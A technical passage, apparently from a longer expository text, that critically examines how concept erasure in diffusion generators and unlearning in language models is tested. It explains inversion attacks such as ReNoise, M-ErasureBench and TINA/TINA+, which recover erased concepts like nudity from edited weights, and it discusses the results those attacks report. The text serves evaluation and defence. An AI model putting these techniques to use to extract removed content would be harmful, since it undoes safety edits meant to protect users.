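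A classifier's error rates can also change with the edit. ESD only reduced churches from 73.8% to 54.2%, and according to the paper it sometimes removed the cross and left the rest of the building. Most people would still call the result a church, but a classifier that relies on crosses might not. It therefore helps to have people label a sample of the edited model's own images, including some that the classifier passed as clean. As another precaution, Saha and colleagues ran four automatic checkers, which agreed to within about three points on each edited model's overall rate for erased concepts. Their results are therefore unlikely to be due to a quirk of one checker, although all four could make the same mistake.

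### Whether other abilities survive

A generator that draws only grey static would pass every test so far, so the tester also has to ask for things the edit was supposed to leave alone. The most revealing requests are for close neighbours of the target. In EMMA, for example, the methods had trouble drawing motorbikes after erasing bicycles. The original model drew objects similar to the erased one 94.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% after editing with MACE. MACE scored 91.6% on randomly chosen objects, the kind most earlier papers tested.

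Saha and colleagues found larger losses. Detection of the concepts that should have survived the edits fell from about 92% to between 53% and 68%. The edited models also put attributes on the wrong object more often, in 52% to 62% of images, up from about 35% before the edits. For example, a model edited to remove benches might draw a wooden bird when asked for a wooden bench and a bird.

Stronger erasure tends to do more damage to the model's other images. Raising ESD's $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity it removed from 83% to 92%, but a classifier's accuracy at recognising ordinary objects in the model's images dropped by 34% instead of 7%. UCE can erase about 100 artists before general image quality suffers, and at 500 the images no longer match their prompts well.

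Erasing a concept can lower image quality even when the detection rate for other objects stays high. In EraseBench, UCE affected similar objects the least, with the model drawing them 82.7% of the time, compared with 85.0% for the original model. But when eleven people compared pairs of images of unerased concepts, they preferred the original model's image quality to UCE's in 74.2% of their judgements.

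### What zero hits can prove

Suppose a tester generates 1,000 images and finds no churches. The true rate could still be above zero. If each image has probability $p$ of showing a church, the chance of seeing none in $n$ images is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

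If a classifier finds no churches in 1,000 images, the upper bound on the rate is about 0.3%, or 3,000 churches in a million requests. If the classifier misses a fifth of churches, the bound rises to about 0.37%. Gandikota and colleagues generated 500 images of each of ten objects and reported 0.0% for five of them, which is compatible with rates of up to 0.6%, or 6,000 in a million. A tester would need about three million images without the target to lower the bound to one in a million.

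Whether that is good enough depends on the target and the traffic. A few thousand unwanted churches in a million pictures would be harmless, but the same rate of sexual images on a service for children would be a serious failure.

The calculation also assumes that the test images are independent draws from the requests people will make. This is often the weaker assumption. A thousand images may come from ten prompts with a hundred seeds each, which makes them good evidence about those ten prompts but much weaker evidence about other prompts. If the tester counts each prompt as one trial, the same formula with $n = 10$ gives an upper bound of 26%, so about a quarter of similar prompts could still produce churches. When the tester can generate only a thousand images, it is usually better to use a thousand prompts with one seed each than ten prompts with a hundred.

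### Exams for language models

For a language model, asking for the target usually means setting an exam. WMDP consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still measures forgetting by accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity parts. Multiple-choice tests take little effort to run and grade, but they give the model some help, because the right answer is among the options and a model may recognise an answer that it couldn't have written.

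Guessing also makes the score harder to interpret. A model that knows a share $q$ of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score $0.25 + 0.75q$ on average, so a score of 40% corresponds to knowing 20%. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) used the biology test's 1,273 questions. On a test that long, luck can move a pure guesser's score by up to about 2.4 points either way. A model that still knew 3% of the answers, or 38 of them, would score about 27% on average, too close to a pure guesser's 25% to distinguish reliably. Those 38 answers might be trivia or include something dangerous, so a tester should look at which questions the model gets right on repeated attempts with the options shuffled.

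Free-form answers are closer to what a user would ask for, and guessing earns almost no credit. Scores in the two formats can differ widely. In the attack by Feng and colleagues, the score was only about half as high when the model had to write out its answers. The gap may be different for ordinary questions.

A model may score low on free answers because it lacks the fact, because it refuses, or because it writes nonsense, which is a likely result of a method like RMU that scrambles activations. The grader should count these outcomes separately and give no credit for gibberish that happens to contain the right word. The same grading problem arises when testers try to train knowledge back in. As with images, the check on surviving abilities should cover subjects close to the target. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* uses MMLU, a general exam in many academic subjects, and concentrates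 on topics similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity.

### How far to trust the result

Generation from scratch measures what ordinary users will see. If a company runs the model on its own servers and mainly worries that customers will come across nudity by accident, it can measure that risk almost directly with requests sampled from real traffic. The harder tests would add little.

Success on this test is stronger evidence than failure. If the edited model draws a dog from a vague description, and a never-trained model wouldn't, the edit didn't remove everything. If it draws no dog, the tester knows only that these requests didn't work. The model may be unable to draw a dog, or it may still be able to but no longer do so in response to those words. Lu and colleagues treat these as two separate mechanisms of erasure. The same problem arises with language models, which can fail to state an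 answer that a probe still reads from their activations.

The second explanation is plausible for UCE, which changes only the matrices that process the prompt and leaves intact whatever the other layers learned about churches. It may also be true of ESD-x. ESD-u retrains layers that work on the image itself, but it trains them on how to respond to the concept's name, and a score from text prompts can't show whether they lost the content or only learned to avoid it. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* nevertheless concludes that its method removes the concept from the weights and makes them safe to distribute. Its experiments don't support a claim that strong, because they only count and rate images produced from prompts, and anyone who downloads the weights can bypass the prompt and start the generator from an image or a chosen seed.

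## Reconstruct a supplied image

Anyone who has an edited generator's weights can use inversion instead of varying the prompt, searching for a seed that reproduces a chosen picture of the target, such as a church. A good copy shows that the edited model can still produce that picture from some seed, regardless of how it responds to the prompt "church".

### Running the generator backwards

The encoder turns the picture into a latent, $z_0$. Inversion then adds noise to the latent step by step to produce a seed, $z_T$. The tester runs the generator from $z_T$ to remove the noise as usual, then decodes the result.

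The usual method needs a generator that adds no fresh random numbers along the way. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, introduced a sampler with this property, known as DDIM. Each step uses the predicted noise to estimate the clean latent, $\hat z_0$, and then mixes the same noise back in, in a smaller amount:

$$\hat z_0 = \big(z_t - e_t\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\big)\big/\sqrt{\alpha_t}, \qquad z_{t-1} = \hat z_0\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}} + e_t\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}$$

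Here $e_t = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$ is the noise that the network predicts at step $t$, and $c$ is the encoded prompt. The two formulas become simpler if $\bar z_t$ stands for $z_t/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ and $\sigma_t$ for $\sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t}$, the ratio of noise to picture at step $t$:

$$\bar z_{t-1} = \bar z_t - (\sigma_t - \sigma_{t-1})\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

So generation subtracts some predicted noise at each step, and inversion has to add it back:

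$$\bar z_t = \bar z_{t-1} + (\sigma_t - \sigma_{t-1})\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

The trouble is that the right-hand side contains $z_t$, which is the very thing the step is supposed to find. Plain DDIM inversion gets around this by feeding the network the latent it already has:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) \approx \epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},t,c)$$

If the steps are small, the two latents are nearly the same, and so are the predictions. But each step still adds a slightly wrong amount of noise. *Schedule Your Edit* (2024) explains that these errors accumulate from step to step, and that the copy becomes visibly distorted with fewer, larger steps.

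*ReNoise* (Garibi, Patashnik and colleagues, 2024) reduces this drift. The method feeds the rough estimate of $z_t$ to the network to get a better noise prediction, then redoes the step from $z_{t-1}$ with that prediction. It repeats this several times and averages the later estimates. The estimates converged in the paper's experiments, but they are not guaranteed to.

Prompts add a further source of error. Generators usually exaggerate the effect of the prompt, a technique called classifier-free guidance:

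$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for an empty prompt, and $w$ sets the guidance strength. According to *Improving Tuning-Free Real Image Editing with Proximal Guidance* (2023), the accumulated error of DDIM inversion makes the copy worse when $w$ is above 1. When the prompt is empty, the bracketed term is zero and $w$ has no effect, so a good copy is easier to get from any model, edited or not.

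### Comparing the copy with the original

The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. For pictures whose brightness values run from 0 to 255, it is

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two pictures' pixel values. At 25 dB, the threshold for high quality in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, a typical pixel value is off by about 14 levels out of 255. At 34 dB it is off by about 5, and at 15 dB by about 45. Every 6 dB halves the error.

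PSNR measures how closely a copy's pixels match the original's, regardless of what the picture shows. A copy could lose a small cross from a church roof with hardly any drop in score, while an otherwise perfect copy shifted a few pixels to the left could score badly. Fine texture also lowers the score, so brick walls and brushstrokes score worse than skin or sky. A tester therefore also needs a classifier to check that the target is still in the copy.

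### Nine erasure methods and six concepts

Rusanovsky and colleagues hypothesized that if a concept has been successfully erased from a model, no likely seed can produce a good picture of it. They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with nine erasure methods (ESD, UCE, SalUn, Forget-Me-Not, EraseDiff, Scissorhands, SPM, AC and AdvUnlearn) and six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and a fish called the tench. Not every method was applied to every concept, so there were 42 edited models.

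For each model, they inverted captioned pictures of the erased concept. For comparison, they also inverted pictures that didn't show the concept, taken from COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday photographs. They used ReNoise with 50 inversion steps and 5 rounds of refinement per step, with each picture's caption as the prompt.

All 42 models returned good copies. The average PSNR ranged from 27.2 dB, for Van Gogh pictures after AdvUnlearn, to 34.3 dB, for nudity after Scissorhands. Each edited model's average differed from the unedited generator's by less than half a decibel, and the classifier's detection rates were within four points of those for the unedited generator. The classifier recognised a tench in only 76% to 78% of the tench copies, but it did no better on the unedited generator's copies, so the low rate isn't a sign of erasure.

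The match is close partly because the same edited model ran both inversion and generation. An edit may change the noise that the model predicts for the word "church", but inversion adds that changed prediction and generation removes it, so much of the change cancels.

The team repeated the nudity test with null-text inversion, which also adjusts the encoding of the empty prompt to fit the picture. This time one edited model, SalUn, did worse than the unedited generator. Its copies averaged 27.0 dB, with nudity detected in 86% of them, compared with 30.1 dB and 99% for the unedited generator. Three other edited models stayed within about 1.2 dB of the unedited generator. Reconstruction by this technique is doubtful evidence of memory, since *TINA+* (2026) reports that it can yield recognisable target-like images even from a random network.

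They also tested a version of UCE adapted to Flux, a newer generator with a different architecture. The edited and unedited models' scores differed by only 0.01 dB, with both at about 34 dB for parachutes and 36 dB for nudity. This is weak evidence about successful edits, because other researchers had already found that this version of UCE doesn't work well on Flux.

### How far the seeds are from random noise

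The other half of the hypothesis concerns likelihood. The generator normally starts from a seed whose $k = 4 \times 64 \times 64 = 16{,}384$ numbers are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a seed under that distribution is

$$\text{NLL}(z) = \frac{k}{2}\ln 2\pi + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i^2$$

and a lower value means a higher probability density. For a seed that really is random, each $z_i^2$ averages 1, so

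$$\text{mean} = \frac{k}{2}(\ln 2\pi + 1) \approx 23{,}250, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{k/2} \approx 90$$

A seed is normal if its NLL is close to 23,250, and a lower NLL isn't better. A seed of all zeros has the lowest possible NLL, about 15,000, but the generator never received such a seed in training and produces poor images from it.

Because the raw values are hard to interpret, Rusanovsky and colleagues compare two sets of seeds, those of the pictures of the erased concept ($E$) and those of the COCO pictures ($R$). Their relative distance is

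$$d = \frac{\text{EMD}(E, N)}{\text{EMD}(R, N)}$$

where $N$ stands for truly random seeds and EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the work it takes to reshape one histogram of NLL values into another. If $d$ is 1, pictures of the erased concept are as far from random noise as ordinary photographs are. A good edit should make it much larger. In the paper's invented example of a successful edit, $d$ is 43.

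With one seed per picture, the highest value for a real edit is 2.49, for ESD and parachutes. The paper's supplement lists this value as 2.43, and the table gives the supplement's figures.

| Concept | PSNR, unedited | PSNR, edited models | $d$, unedited | $d$, edited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 34.2 dB | 34.1–34.3 dB | 1.37 | 0.54–1.45 |
| Van Gogh | 27.6 dB | 27.2–27.6 dB | 1.76 | 1.18–1.77 |
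| Church | 28.7 dB | 28.7–28.8 dB | 2.06 | 1.78–2.17 |
| Garbage truck | 29.0 dB | 28.9–29.0 dB | 1.98 | 1.05–1.94 |
| Parachute | 32.5 dB | 32.3–32.5 dB | 2.17 | 1.77–2.43 |
| Tench | 31.4 dB | 31.4 dB | 0.52 | 0.42–1.03 |

The unedited generator already scores 2.17 on parachutes, so most of ESD's 2.43 was there before the edit. The published figures are also consistent with squared distances, so a ratio of 2.49 means the seeds of parachute pictures were only about 1.6 times as far from random seeds as the COCO seeds were.

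Values below 1 are harder to interpret than the paper suggests, because the ratio evidently depends on the kind of picture as well as on the edit. Rusanovsky and colleagues take such values as a sign that something is wrong with the edited model, or that the edit affected the word but not the concept. However, even the unedited generator scores 0.52 on tench.

### What "high likelihood" means

The paper concludes that edited models can produce erased concepts from "high-likelihood seeds". But its histogram for one model, which EraseDiff had edited to remove nudity, shows that the model is unlikely to draw such a seed by chance, despite what the phrase might suggest.

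| Seeds | Mean NLL | Standard deviation | Distance from the random mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 23,300 | 91 | None |
| Inverted pictures of nudity | 24,400 | 486 | About 13 standard deviations of a random draw |
| Inverted COCO pictures | 24,900 | 335 | About 18 standard deviations of a random draw |

The chance that a random draw scores as high as the average nudity seed is below 1 in $10^{29}$. The COCO seeds are even less likely, which is why $d$ is only 0.54 for this model. The nudity seeds are therefore "likely" only in the paper's sense of being similar to the seeds of other inverted pictures, all of which are extremely unlikely starting points.

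This model is an extreme case. If the supplement reports squared distances, the typical gap between the erased concept's seeds and random ones was about 3 to 9 standard deviations for 40 of the 42 edited models. It was about 14 and 16 for the other two, which EraseDiff and Scissorhands had edited to remove nudity. At about 3 standard deviations, the NLL is unusual but not absurd for a random seed.

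Even a normal NLL wouldn't show that a seed is random, because the formula only uses the sum of the squared numbers. Sorting the 16,384 numbers of a random seed from smallest to largest would destroy any resemblance to noise but leave the NLL unchanged. The NLL also can't detect a faint image of a church in the seed if the sum of the squares is normal.

Inverted seeds do contain such traces. In *There and Back Again*, Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024) generated pictures from known seeds, inverted them with plain DDIM inversion, and compared the recovered seeds with the true ones. They averaged the 20 strongest correlations between numbers within small patches of the seeds. For SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, the average was 0.155 in the recovered seeds and 0.036 in random noise. The recovered seeds also varied less where the picture had a plain surface such as sky, and in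 some models they showed the coarse shape of the object. The researchers trace the problem mainly to the first few inversion steps and found that earlier attempts to improve inversion didn't fully fix it.

The inversion settings also affect the NLL. Rusanovsky and colleagues found that it fell sharply after a certain number of ReNoise refinement rounds. The copy of one church picture also got worse with 10 rounds instead of 5, dropping from 26.3 dB to 16.9 dB. ReNoise has an optional setting that makes the predicted noise statistically closer to random noise, which Garibi and colleagues added because it makes pictures easier to edit. If a tester switches it on, the likelihood test partly measures normality that the setting itself produced.

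The comparison with COCO pictures is still valid. The edits didn't push pictures of the erased concept toward unusually strange seeds, and it is fair to conclude that inversion works on them much as it does on other pictures. But inversion doesn't measure how often users will see a church. That depends on the share of random seeds that lead to one, which can be measured by generating images from scratch.

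### Many seeds for the same picture

Rusanovsky and colleagues searched for several very different seeds for one picture, to see whether a developer could block the picture by finding and blocking the seed that produces it. They took an unrelated COCO photograph, such as a street scene, and found a latent that the decoder turned into that photograph. They then adjusted the latent over 3,000 steps until the decoder produced the church instead. Inverting this new latent gave a seed for the church, and starting from a different photograph gave a different seed.

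They did this for five pictures per concept, with at least ten seeds each. The average cosine distance between seeds for the same picture was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. A distance of 0 means two seeds point in the same direction, and the distance between independent random seeds is very close to 1. In a larger search on a model from which ESD had erased garbage trucks, they found 1,000 seeds for a single garbage truck picture. The average distance between these seeds was 0.71 and the smallest was 0.56. They suspect there are many more.

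Blocking individual seeds is therefore hopeless, but the copies were worse than in the main experiment. The averages for churches, garbage trucks and Van Gogh pictures were between 22.8 and 24.3 dB, below the paper's 25 dB threshold for high quality. Some relative distances also rose well above 2.49. ESD reached 6.57 on Van Gogh and 4.47 on churches, compared with 4.89 and 2.94 for the unedited generator. Much of the distance was again present without editing, though here ESD did push the seeds somewhat further out.

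The seeds for a given picture were also all nearly the same distance from the seed that ordinary inversion had found for it. In one example, the distances averaged about 152, with a standard deviation of 2.7. The paper interprets this as a sphere of memories around the original seed. But nearly equal distances are normal in a space with 16,384 dimensions, where two random seeds are almost always about 181 apart, whatever the model has learned.

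The variety of latents for one picture comes mainly from the stage that adjusts the latent, which uses only the decoder. ESD, for example, doesn't change the decoder, so we can't infer much from this variety about whether its edit worked.

### A church in shuffled patches

If inversion can find a seed for any picture, a good copy of a church doesn't show whether the model retains the concept of a church. Rusanovsky and colleagues raised this worry themselves and ran a check. They cut a picture of a church into 8 × 8 patches and shuffled them. They then inverted the scrambled picture with a model edited to remove churches, generated it again, and put the patches back in order.

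The model copied the scrambled picture badly, at about 15 dB. The seed's NLL was 23,890, compared with 23,050 for the intact church. A classifier's confidence that the reassembled picture showed a church fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001. The reassembled picture's CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches a text, was still 0.29 for the word "church", about a tenth less than the original's 0.32.

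Rusanovsky and colleagues argue that the method gives coherent results and doesn't simply accept everything, because both the copy and the seed got worse for an abnormal picture. A second check in the supplement supports this. They generated a picture from an extremely unlikely seed, with an NLL of about 80 million, and inverted it. Inversion returned a seed with an ordinary NLL of about 24,000, but the copy reached only 19.6 dB. They conclude that testers must consider both scores together, because the likelihood of a seed means little when the copy is poor.

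The PSNR result is reasonable evidence that inversion can't reconstruct just any image, at least with these settings. The likelihood result is weaker evidence. The scrambled church's seed has a value of 23,890, about 7 standard deviations above the random mean, but the average COCO photograph in the EraseDiff histogram is farther from that mean, at 24,900. The two values probably come from different edited models, so the comparison is loose, but the seed would hardly count as unlikely by the standard the paper applies to ordinary photographs.

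The check also can't distinguish a model that retains knowledge of churches from one that has only learned what photographs look like. Shuffling patches turns a natural picture into an unnatural one, full of sharp edges that are hard to copy whatever they show, so the check can only separate a model that is good at natural pictures from one that copies everything. Testing for knowledge of churches would require a generator trained without pictures of them, or at least several unfamiliar but natural-looking objects. In addition, the check used only one picture.

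### Seeds from the edited model or from a stand-in

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) use inversion as one part of a benchmark. They generated 150 pictures of each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then inverted the pictures with DDIM, regenerated them with models edited by ESD, UCE or Receler, and used an object detector to look for the target. They call the detection rate the concept reproduction rate.

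In one setting they found the seed with the edited model, which requires its weights. In the other they found it with the unedited generator and then gave it to the edited model. An attacker could use the second method without the edited weights, as long as the service lets users choose the starting seed. They also tried four prompts: an empty prompt, "image", "object", and the name of the target.

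| Seed found with | Prompt | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inversion, random seed | Name of the target | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Edited model | Empty | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Edited model | "image" | 70.7% | 74.7% | 77.3% |
| Edited model | "object" | 55.7% | 47.9% | 56.9% |
| Edited model | Name of the target | 57.5% | 91.2% | 59.7% |
| Unedited generator | Empty | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
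| Unedited generator | "image" | 40.7% | 58.9% | 44.8% |
| Unedited generator | "object" | 53.1% | 36.9% | 54.4% |
| Unedited generator | Name of the target | 39.5% | 34.7% | 28.0% |

With seeds from the edited model and an empty prompt, all three methods failed almost completely. The target appeared in 93% to 95% of images, compared with 96.1% when the unedited generator is asked for it by name, so nearly every target in the source pictures came back. Receler did no better than the others, although its training against adversarial prompts had protected it well from text attacks.

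Weng and colleagues conclude that current methods disrupt the link between words and images without fully erasing the concept. The table is consistent with that view but can't establish it, because the benchmark doesn't report scores after inversion for the unedited generator or for one that never saw the target. The source images are also easy to invert because Stable Diffusion generated them.

The missing rows also matter for the comparison of prompts. The benchmark used a guidance strength of 7.5, which magnifies inversion errors for every prompt except the empty one. This magnification could explain why the prompt "image", which names no target, lowered the rates by about 17 to 22 points when the seeds came from the edited models. It might also explain why UCE did so badly when the prompt named the target. UCE makes the erased name act like a replacement text, and if that text is close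 to an empty prompt, guidance magnifies the errors very little.

The surrogate setting is in some ways a better test of the edit. Inversion adds the noise that the unedited generator predicts, while the edited model subtracts its own prediction, so the two no longer cancel. With an empty prompt, UCE's rate stayed at 95.2%, probably because UCE edits how the model processes particular words, which an empty prompt lacks. ESD's rate fell to 57.3%, so its edit evidently changes what the model does even without the word.

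Weng and colleagues also took seeds from the slightly different Stable Diffusion 1.5. With an empty prompt, the rates were 89.9% for ESD, 78.1% for UCE and 90.5% for Receler. If a mismatch between the two models protected ESD, a larger mismatch shouldn't have helped the attacker, as it did here. Weng and colleagues suggest that these seeds fall outside the region where the edited models learned to suppress the target. They write that the rates are consistently higher than with seeds from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the rate for UCE is 17 points lower, so neither explanation fits all three methods.

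The same team proposes a defence called IRECE. Partway through generation, it finds the part of the latent that corresponds to the target and replaces that part with fresh noise. In the hardest setting, this lowered the rates to 35.1% for ESD, 54.4% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler, and left the rest of each picture mostly intact. Like a filter, IRECE runs alongside the model and doesn't change the weights, so it can protect an image-editing service but not a model that people download.

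## Decide whether the image came from the model or from the example

When an edited generator reproduces a tester's picture of a church, the church may have come from the weights or from the seed, because the tester computed the seed from that picture. The sampler's mathematics gives a reason to suspect the seed.

### Every picture has a seed

Each DDIM step subtracts some predicted noise from the rescaled latent $\bar z$ as the noise level $\sigma$ falls. With infinitely small steps, this becomes a differential equation:

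$$\frac{d\bar z}{d\sigma} = \epsilon_\theta(\bar z, \sigma)$$

Two solutions of such an equation can't merge or cross if the network's prediction changes smoothly with its input. An ideal sampler therefore maps every seed to exactly one latent, and every latent traces back to exactly one seed. This is true whatever the network has learned, so even a generator trained without any pictures of churches has a seed for every picture of one.

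Real samplers take a few dozen steps, so the map is only approximately one-to-one. A single inversion step is certain to have exactly one solution if

$$(\sigma_t - \sigma_{t-1})\,L < 1$$

where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the prediction can change as the latent changes. This condition, too, is about smoothness and step size.

The seed can also hold the whole picture without compression, because it has 16,384 numbers, as many as the latent. Even a network that always predicts zero noise, and so contains no information about any picture, would produce a perfect copy. The equation would leave $\bar z$ unchanged, so the seed would be the picture's own latent scaled down to about 7% of its strength under Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, and the sampler would scale it back up.

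Weng and colleagues got rates above 90% with an empty prompt, which is roughly what an accurate inversion would give for any picture, whether or not the concept it shows had been erased.

### A likely seed can belong to an unlikely picture

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* tries to meet this objection by asking how likely the seed is, but the likelihood of a seed is only part of the likelihood of the picture. Let $f$ be the speed and direction in which the latent moves as the noise level rises from 0 to its maximum at $T$. The change-of-variables formula from probability theory then gives

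$$\log p_0(z_0) = \log p_T(z_T) + \int_0^T \nabla\cdot f(z_t,t)\,dt$$

The first term on the right is the log-likelihood of the seed, which is all that the seed test measures. The second is the volume term, in which the divergence $\nabla\cdot f$ measures how fast a small cloud of neighbouring latents expands as the latents are mapped to seeds. If the cloud shrinks, a wide range of pictures maps to a small range of seeds, so the generator will rarely produce any of those pictures.

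A one-dimensional example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a picture is a single number and that churches are the numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. An edited generator draws churches only once in 1,000 images, spread evenly over that range, and otherwise draws numbers near −1 or 1 equally often. The map from seeds to pictures is increasing and symmetric, so the church at 0 comes from the seed 0, which has the highest density of any seed. But all the churches together come from seeds between about −0.00125 and 0.00125. The sampler stretches that sliver 400-fold, and the church's density is the seed's density divided by 400:

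$$\frac{0.399}{400} \approx 0.001$$

An edit can make churches rare and still leave them with ordinary seeds. A tester can estimate the volume term by checking how the network's predictions respond to small random changes in the latent. Even then, the result is the density at one picture, not the probability that the model will generate a church.

### Inversion without any text

Most erasure methods change how the generator responds to words, so a natural next step is to leave words out altogether. *TINA* (2026) introduced an attack that inverts a picture with an empty prompt, and in August 2026 the same team published a revised version as *TINA+*. TINA starts from the plain DDIM estimate of $z_t$ and then adjusts it by gradient descent until it satisfies the exact equation, by minimising

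$$\big\|\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,\big[\bar z_{t-1} + (\sigma_t-\sigma_{t-1})\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big] - z_t\big\|^2$$

TINA does this for 25 rounds at each of 50 steps. After ESD erased the tench from Stable Diffusion 1.4, plain inversion with a text prompt brought the fish back in 30% of cases, TINA with too few rounds in 46%, and the full version in 70%.

The team tested the revised attack on twelve erasure methods, each applied to the kinds of target it was designed for. The table compares the attack with UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for three to five tokens to add to the prompt and was the strongest of the five text attacks the team tried. The rates are averages over eight edited models per target.

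| Target | UnlearnDiffAtk | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 57.5% | 91.7% |
| Van Gogh's style | 46.9% | 66.8% |
| Churches | 49.8% | 89.5% |
| Garbage trucks | 39.3% | 79.3% |
| Parachutes | 56.8% | 88.5% |
| Tench | 32.3% | 75.0% |

The attack also worked on PixArt, a generator built on a different type of network. After the team used ESD to erase parachutes from it, ordinary requests produced a parachute in 0 of 50 images, but inversion produced one in 42 of 50.

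*TINA* calls a successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge persists. But the two attacks give the model very different amounts of information about the image. One supplies three tokens from a vocabulary of about 49,000, which can carry at most 47 bits, far too few to describe a particular photograph. TINA supplies 16,384 numbers computed from the picture it then tries to recover.

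On churches, UnlearnDiffAtk's success ranged from 4% to 98% depending on the edit, as one would expect if some edits are much more thorough than others, but TINA+ stayed between 78% and 94%. It scored 92% both on Forget-Me-Not, which text attacks defeat easily, and on AdvUnlearn, which resists them well. Perhaps neither edit removes anything visual, or perhaps the score mostly reflects how well inversion copies pictures, whatever the edit. The results tables leave out the unedited generator, so they don't help to decide between these explanations.

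### What a random network returns

The team's own control casts serious doubt on the first version of the attack. They replaced Stable Diffusion's denoising network with one that had untrained random weights, but still used a trained decoder. They then inverted 50 pictures in Van Gogh's style and 50 of Taylor Swift, and used a classifier to check the copies for the style or the face.

| Inversion method, random network | Van Gogh's style | Taylor Swift |
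|---|---|---|
| Plain DDIM | 48% | 86% |
| TINA | 60% | 88% |
| TINA with a noisy start | 28% | 60% |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

A random network, which has learned nothing, "recovered" Taylor Swift in 88% of cases. On Van Gogh's style, TINA averaged 69.5% across the eight edited generators, about ten points above the random network's rate of about 60%. With 50 pictures, chance alone can move a rate of 60% by up to about 14 points either way. One edited generator scored lower than the random network. It was edited with STEREO, a method that trains against adversarial prompts, and TINA brought back Van Gogh's style in 44% of its images.

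A better inversion method isn't necessarily a better test. TINA beat plain DDIM on the random network as well as on the edited ones, because it is better at finding seeds for any picture.

### How the energy constraint works

To rule out such copies, the team looked at the latent's energy, $\|z_t\|^2$, which is the sum of its squared numbers. When a program adds real random noise to a picture, the expected energy at step $t$ is

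$$m_t = \alpha_t\,\|z_0\|^2 + (1-\alpha_t)\,k$$

with $k = 16{,}384$. The energy should therefore rise from that of the clean latent towards $k$. On the unedited Stable Diffusion, inversion followed this curve reasonably well. On the random network, the energy went the other way and collapsed. The network that always predicts zero would do the same, since its seed is a dimmed copy of the picture with less than 1% of the expected energy. A random network probably works in much the same way, with the picture hidden in a faint seed.

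TINA+ measures the shortfall in standard deviations and penalises it when it gets too large:

$$r_t = \frac{\|z_t\|^2 - m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}, \qquad \text{penalty} = \max(0,\,-r_t-10)^2$$

The variance is $v_t = 2(1-\alpha_t)^2 k + 4\alpha_t(1-\alpha_t)\|z_0\|^2$. At the last step, one standard deviation is about 181, so a seed can fall about 11% short of the expected energy before the penalty applies. This rule prevents the random network from keeping a faint copy of the picture, so the inversion produces a seed that reproduces the picture badly.

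The other change in TINA+ is to skip the first tenth of the inversion steps and add real random noise to the picture, because inversion is delicate in the first few steps, where there is very little noise. On its own, this change roughly halved the random network's Van Gogh rate and cut its Taylor Swift rate to 60%. Combined with the penalty, it cut both rates to 0 out of 50.

On the unedited Stable Diffusion, the penalty stays inactive because the energy is already plausible. The average Van Gogh rate for edited models is also nearly the same, at 66.8% with TINA+ and 69.5% with TINA. With TINA+, the gap between the edited generators and the random network is about 67 points, which is too large to be chance, so the edited generators have something that the random network lacks.

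The 0% is not a fully independent check, because the team designed the penalty around the way the random network had failed. It shows that the constraint prevents that particular failure. Energy is also just one number per latent, and many very unnatural latents have the right energy.

### A random network is not a never-trained model

The larger gap in the evidence is that a random network has learned nothing at all, so it doesn't show what would happen with a model that lacks only churches. A generator trained on all the same pictures except churches could still generate walls, towers, windows and sky. It would predict the noise in a photograph of a building well, and its inverted seeds would probably have normal energy, so the penalty wouldn't affect them. The one-to-one argument implies that it would also have a seed for every church. TINA+ might well reconstruct most of the churches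 from such a generator, but the team didn't test one.

Suppose the unedited generator reconstructs 92% of the churches it is given and the edited one reconstructs 90%. If a never-trained generator reconstructs 20%, excess recovery is (90 − 20)/(92 − 20), or 0.97, and the edit removed almost nothing. If the never-trained generator also reconstructs 90%, excess recovery is zero. We can't tell which case holds from the edited generator's 90% alone.

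The team chose parachutes for the PixArt experiment because PixArt can't draw a tench, but running the inversion on PixArt with pictures of tench would have been an easy partial control. If PixArt had reconstructed most of them, a high reconstruction rate clearly wouldn't show that a generator can draw the fish. This wouldn't fully replace a model never trained on tench, since PixArt may have seen tench in training without learning to draw them on request.

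The team also took 50 seeds for each of four erased objects and plotted the seeds and the activations they caused in the middle of the edited generators. The seeds formed no visible groups, but the activations separated neatly into fish, churches, parachutes and garbage trucks. *TINA+* describes this as consistent with leftover representations of the concepts. But these four kinds of photograph look very different, and a network may separate them by general features such as sky or metal. The classifier that Gao and colleagues trained without one class also had features that separated most images of that class from the other classes.

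### When a failed search is more informative

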